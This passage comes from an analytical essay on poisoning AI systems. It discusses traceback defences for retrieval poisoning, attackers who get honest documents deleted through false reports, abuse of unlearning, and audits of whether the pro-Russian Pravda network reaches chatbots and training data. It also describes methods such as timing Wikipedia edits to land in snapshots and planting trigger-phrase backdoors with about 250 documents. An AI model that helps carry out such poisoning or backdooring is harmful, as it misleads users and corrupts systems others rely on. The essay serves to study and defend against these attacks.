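Deletion works well in these experiments, but both traceback systems start from a single reported question. If the attacker also planted false notices about Harwick's Sunday hours, those notices remain until someone complains about an answer about Sunday. In one RAGOrigin test, several attackers had poisoned different questions and a user reported only one. RAGOrigin correctly identified the texts behind that report but left the others in place.

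Many systems save answers to common questions to avoid generating them again, and a saved answer of "nine o'clock" would also remain after the notice it came from was deleted. The RAGForensics and RAGOrigin experiments don't cover saved answers, but an operator can easily clear them if they remember to.

A summary written from the planted notice is harder to find. Suppose the system compiles a weekly page of opening hours and adds it to its own knowledge base. The page then repeats the false time under the library's name. Someone who searched only for the attacker's uploads would miss this page, but RAGOrigin might still flag it, since its scores don't depend on who wrote a document.

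An agent's memory causes the same problem when it keeps part of a session in which the agent read poisoned text, as in the MemoryDojo benchmark.

On the open web, the operator can block a page but usually can't delete it, and the same text may appear at another address. Even if the page's author deletes it, the deletion may not take effect immediately, as Liu and colleagues found with their test articles. If a web crawler has also copied the page into a training set, the operator may have to deal with poisoned weights as well.

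Saved answers, summaries and memories, like trained weights, keep the effect of a document after it is removed. They are much easier to repair than weights, because people can read them and the system can usually regenerate them from clean sources. To do that, the operator has to know which ones came from the planted text.

### Records of where text came from

A provenance record stores where each document came from, who added it and when. A useful record would also list the documents behind every summary, saved answer and memory. When traceback finds one planted notice, the operator can look up everything derived from it and everything else the same account uploaded. The operator would then find the false Sunday hours before anyone complained about them.

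The system has to create the record as the document arrives. In Kumar and Sahaym's design, the system assigns each document a source identity at that point and does not count the document's claims about itself as evidence. Otherwise, an attacker could name the library as the author. The design still relies on the login system to stop one person from opening many accounts.

These records are more informative when the operator restricts who can write to the knowledge base. If only six librarians can publish opening hours, the operator can trace a false notice to one of six accounts. A shared mailbox or public upload form narrows the search much less. Holding new documents for review and keeping old versions would also let the operator undo a bad edit and restore the original page.

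A record can identify the account but not the person's intentions. The librarian may have copied the wrong time by mistake, or someone may have stolen the password. Kumar and Sahaym also point out that attackers may want the system to distrust an honest source. Blocking every account linked to a planted document would make that easy.

### Getting honest documents blamed

Traceback begins with a user's report, and users can lie. Suppose someone reports the correct closing time, six o'clock, as an error. RAGForensics looks for documents that support the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true, so it would flag the library's genuine notices. Once the operator deleted them, the chatbot would stop giving that answer, and RAGForensics would treat the change as evidence that an attack had caused it to say six.

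The attacker has then removed honest documents without write access to the knowledge base. The RAGOrigin researchers acknowledge that their system has the same weakness and recommend that a person check each case before anything is deleted. Checking a library's hours takes one phone call, but checking the answer to a contested medical question would be harder because the reviewer may not know the right answer either.

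Attackers can also abuse unlearning, the removal of training examples' influence from a model's weights. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds a small set of training examples that together have very little effect. The attacker then asks the model's owner to delete some of them, as privacy laws may allow, and the remaining examples make the model misclassify a chosen image. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison designed to make unlearning slower and require more computation.

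Mistaken removals are easier to undo in a knowledge base than in model weights. An operator who hides suspect documents from the retriever, instead of deleting them, can restore the legitimate ones once someone has checked them. A company that has retrained its model after a malicious deletion request would have to restore an older copy or train the model again.

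## The Pravda network and the route from search results to training data

A false page on the open web can affect AI systems twice. A chatbot with web search may retrieve it within hours, which is retrieval poisoning. Months later, a company may train a new model on a copy of the page, which is training-data poisoning. Deleting the page eventually stops the first effect but doesn't remove copies already in a training set.

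The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. There is strong evidence that chatbots retrieve its pages and partial evidence that the pages enter training sets. The evidence that they change a model's answers when search is turned off is almost entirely indirect. Public discussion often merges these three claims.

### Sites with few human readers

VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the wider operation behind the network in February 2024. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the agency traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites, which target particular countries, languages or organizations, publish only material that software has copied from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels and translated.

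The theory that these sites exist to influence AI comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project called the technique "LLM grooming", meaning the deliberate placement of large amounts of text where language models will absorb it. Its main evidence is that the sites are poorly suited to human readers. They had no search function, scrolling often failed, and the site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024. The median Telegram channel linked from the sites had eight subscribers.

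The project also considered two other motives: saturating the internet so that other sites would cite the material, and repeating claims to make them more believable. Bad design is compatible with all three motives, but a cheap automated operation would also produce it if nobody involved cared much about the results.

The often-repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours each, in January and February 2025, and scaled up the average. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half the sample. The true figure may be higher, because the sample left out the US site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But many of the articles are copies of one another.

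### NewsGuard's audit and the reply

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, 33.5% of answers repeated the story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

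Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that Russian propagandists had thought of influencing AI this way, but not that Pravda's operators built the network for that purpose.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published the main reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025. They objected that NewsGuard had not released its full question set or scoring rules, and that it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also accused NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as false, although the breakdown in The Decoder suggests that it counted debunkings separately.

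In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five copied very specific claims found only on Pravda sites.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the question:

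| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Specific claims found only on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few or no reliable sources. A chatbot that searches for a story nobody else has covered will find the sites that made it up or spread it. The researchers conclude that a user would rarely encounter Pravda under normal conditions, because that requires a specific question, a poorly covered subject, and ineffective chatbot safeguards. They warn that Russian campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets, so alarmed reports may help the campaigns.

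Their figures also give reason to doubt that Pravda caused most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda but rarely endorsed the false claims. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other false answers may have come from different websites or from the models' training, but the test can't show which.

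The study was small, as its authors acknowledge, and it tested 13 questions many times instead of many questions once. I also think it separates grooming from data voids too sharply. Retrieval poisoning works best where there is little competition, as Liu and colleagues found when they posted articles about an invented concept. A data void explains why a page gets retrieved, whether or not someone planted it there deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues answer that Pravda copies everything, including stories the Western press covers, whereas an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a reasonable argument about intent, but a network that copies everything will also fill voids without aiming at them.

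### Newer audits in 2026

Three audits from late 2026 used newer models, and two of them collected far more answers. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), deliberately chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a study with 6,000 questions generated from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO-accredited research center, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

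| Audit | Systems | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 256 on contested or false claims | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, some with a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | Five leading models | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even on questions drawn from propaganda |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | 18,263 | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

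The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 70% and under 10%. The audits also scored answers differently. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and added a caveat. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%.

A data void can arise even when no one has neglected a subject. News organizations rarely publish articles about events that didn't happen, so an invented event often has no competing coverage at first. In GDI's example, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, this never happened, so mainstream outlets had nothing to report. When asked about it eight times, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, ranging from saying there was no evidence to a plain yes.

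The Latvian results fit the data-void explanation less well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, and the answers were generally factual. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The language of the question seems to have mattered more than a shortage of information. Exposure to these sources also did not rise before the election, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that it came from the assistants' ordinary search practices rather than a coordinated campaign.

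The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models for their treatment of claims from another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% debunked them, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (July 2026).

Blocking known propaganda sites may not change a model's answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with the list they appeared for one. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show an effect. If blocking doesn't change the answers, one likely reason is that the same claims appear on other sites. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most of the documents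 supporting Russian propaganda because mainstream sites also carried them.

So chatbots do retrieve Pravda pages, but mostly for unusual questions, and official Russian media appear far more often.

### From a web page to a training set

For a web page to influence a model through training, a crawler must first find and save it. A developer must then choose that crawl for training data, and the page must pass the developer's filters. The model must also learn something from the page that affects its later answers.

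Pravda pages are in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use as a starting point for training data. The archive adds roughly 2 billion pages a month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes crawling easier.

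DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from those articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. Its tests on older propaganda show how uncertain the later steps are:

- The archive had saved a January 2023 article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, from the Russian state outlet RT, at least 17 times. Given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word.
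- The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried.
- Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, were empty in the archive because their text loads through JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

Propaganda can also reach training data without the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state media in FineWeb, a filtered training corpus made from Common Crawl. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets. State media of all countries made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013, but the proportion of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. The latest part of that rise came mainly from editorially independent state broadcasters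 blocking crawlers. They also found that retrieving a country's state media moved a model's answers on territorial disputes toward that country's claims, so one article can influence a model through both training data and retrieval.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

An attacker doesn't need a page to stay online for long if they know when someone will copy it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how this could work with Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, not on the live site. Wikipedia started these snapshots on known dates and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would copy a given article and insert a false statement just before.

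An editor might remove the statement minutes later, but it would stay in the published copy until the next snapshot. The researchers used the timing of snapshots and the speed of corrections to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, but they did not carry out the attack. They suggested randomizing the order in which articles are saved, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them.

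Retrieval poisoning requires a page to stay available until someone asks the right question, whereas here the false text only has to be present when it is copied. Pravda's operators are not known to have done this, but their material has reached Wikipedia in another way. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites. A developer who blocks Pravda's domains would still train on whatever those articles had taken from Pravda's sites.

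### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) found that a few hundred documents can matter even in a very large training set. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then random words. The intended backdoor was for the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

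About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison was about 0.00016% of the training text. A bigger training set therefore doesn't necessarily require proportionally more poison.

DFRLab cites this result as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of large models, which is too broad. The experiment planted a response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training data, so adding more clean text did not add competing examples of what should follow it. The experiment did not test false beliefs about either well-known or obscure subjects. A false belief about a well-known subject has to compete with every document that states or implies the truth. By the same reasoning, 250 pages giving the wrong hours for Harwick library might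 well be enough, because hardly anyone else writes about its hours.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether poisoning can change a model's beliefs. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models the usual training that turns them into chatbots. Three of four attacks still had a measurable effect. One of these made the models favor a chosen product or a false answer to a factual comparison, without any trigger. An attack that made the models produce gibberish persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but the researchers did not show that so little poisoned data could change beliefs.

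Pravda's known share of training data is far below 0.1%. If its 40,000 archived articles averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 20 million tokens, or about 0.00013% of the 15 trillion in the English part of FineWeb. That is close to the share that planted the backdoor and about 750 times smaller than the share that shifted beliefs. The comparison is crude because Zhang and colleagues aimed all their poison at chosen questions, while Pravda covers many topics. Still, Pravda pages might make up most of a model's training data on an obscure claim.

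### What filtering and deduplication remove

Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, which should make a network of mostly copied pages less effective. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged in a footnote that it didn't know whether developers would catch Pravda's duplicates.

Suppose 40 English-language sites carry the same article and ten monthly crawls save all of them, making 400 copies. Removing duplicates within each crawl, as FineWeb does, leaves ten copies, while removing them across the whole collection leaves one. Li and colleagues calculated that the second method would have cut their state media collection from 118 million articles to 58 million. Translations survive both methods because deduplication compares only wording.

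Quality filters remove pages with garbled text, very little text or a lot of repetition. They would probably catch many of the random-word documents in the backdoor experiment, and perhaps some of Pravda's worst translations. A fluent RT article would pass, since these filters don't check facts.

A developer can also exclude domains by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Pravda and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data. They believed they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda in this way. But domain lists miss text that has spread to other sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced text from Chinese state media in a training corpus and found that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains (*State media control influences large language models*).

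### Answers with search turned off

To test the third claim directly, researchers would train two copies of a model, one with Pravda pages and one without, and compare their answers with search off. None of the Pravda audits did this. They tested chatbots that could search the web, so a false answer might have come from search results or training data. DFRLab got Llama to complete an RT article, but that doesn't settle the question, because a model can memorize a text without giving its claims as answers.

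The closest experiment concerns China. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus closely matched text that the state had scripted or selected. Among the Chinese documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was up to 24%. They then gave Llama 2 13B extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model's answers to questions asked in Chinese were more favorable to China than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording seems to have mattered.

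This shows that training on state media can change a model's weights enough to affect its answers. But Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese text, and the extra training came at the end, so each article probably had a much larger effect than it would have had among trillions of words. The experiment also measured how favorable the answers were, not whether they repeated specific false claims.

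Waight and colleagues report a similar pattern in commercial models. In 75.3% of comparisons, human raters judged the models' answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorable in Chinese than in English. Training on state media would explain this, but other differences between Chinese and English writing might too. The claim about Pravda remains plausible but untested.

### Poison for training that surfaced in search

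In 2026, a group on Reddit tried to poison training data but affected search results instead. The group, r/poison (Reddit's spokesperson called it r/poisonai), started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that the wider movement wants future models to learn so much false information that they become less useful.

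Members of a Reddit group posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after the vice president bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the false date and cause of death when people asked about it. The posts were absurd to human readers, and Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the content clearly satire.

Trump is well known, but on any given day there are few reliable pages confirming that he is still alive. As with the village of Volnoye, the false event had a specific name and date, and there was no matching article with the truth. The summary now appears to be correct, so the retrieval problem was fairly easy to fix. It is not known whether any model has trained on the posts.

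### Governments that pay for AI-friendly content

Researchers have had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from the design of its sites, but some government-funded projects leave written records. In August 2026, The Guardian reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed US think tank with no listed staff. Its website published over half a million words in nine days. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes the institute as the work of an advertising firm that the Israeli government paid nearly $1 million through subcontracts.

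SecurityLab, a Russian news site, gives more detail from The Guardian's investigation in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (2026). The firm, Piro, registered with the US Justice Department as an agent for Israel's government advertising agency. It sells a service for writing material that AI systems will treat as credible. Nearly all the reports had titles phrased like questions to a chatbot. After the first press coverage, the institute disclosed its funding but said the sponsor did not choose topics or approve conclusions.

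The filings are good evidence of who paid, but there is much less evidence that the reports worked. ChatGPT's web searches returned several of the reports, and its answers included a warning about the dispute over the site's origins and funding. Nobody has shown that any model was trained on the reports.

A second Israeli-funded project got closer to entering training data. Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, built ten websites about Israel under a contract that explicitly included influencing how GPT models frame their answers. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites in some tests, and Common Crawl saved their pages 912 times between January and June 2026. The contract is far clearer evidence of intent than anything known about Pravda, but the captures show only that the pages reached an archive that developers may later use for training.
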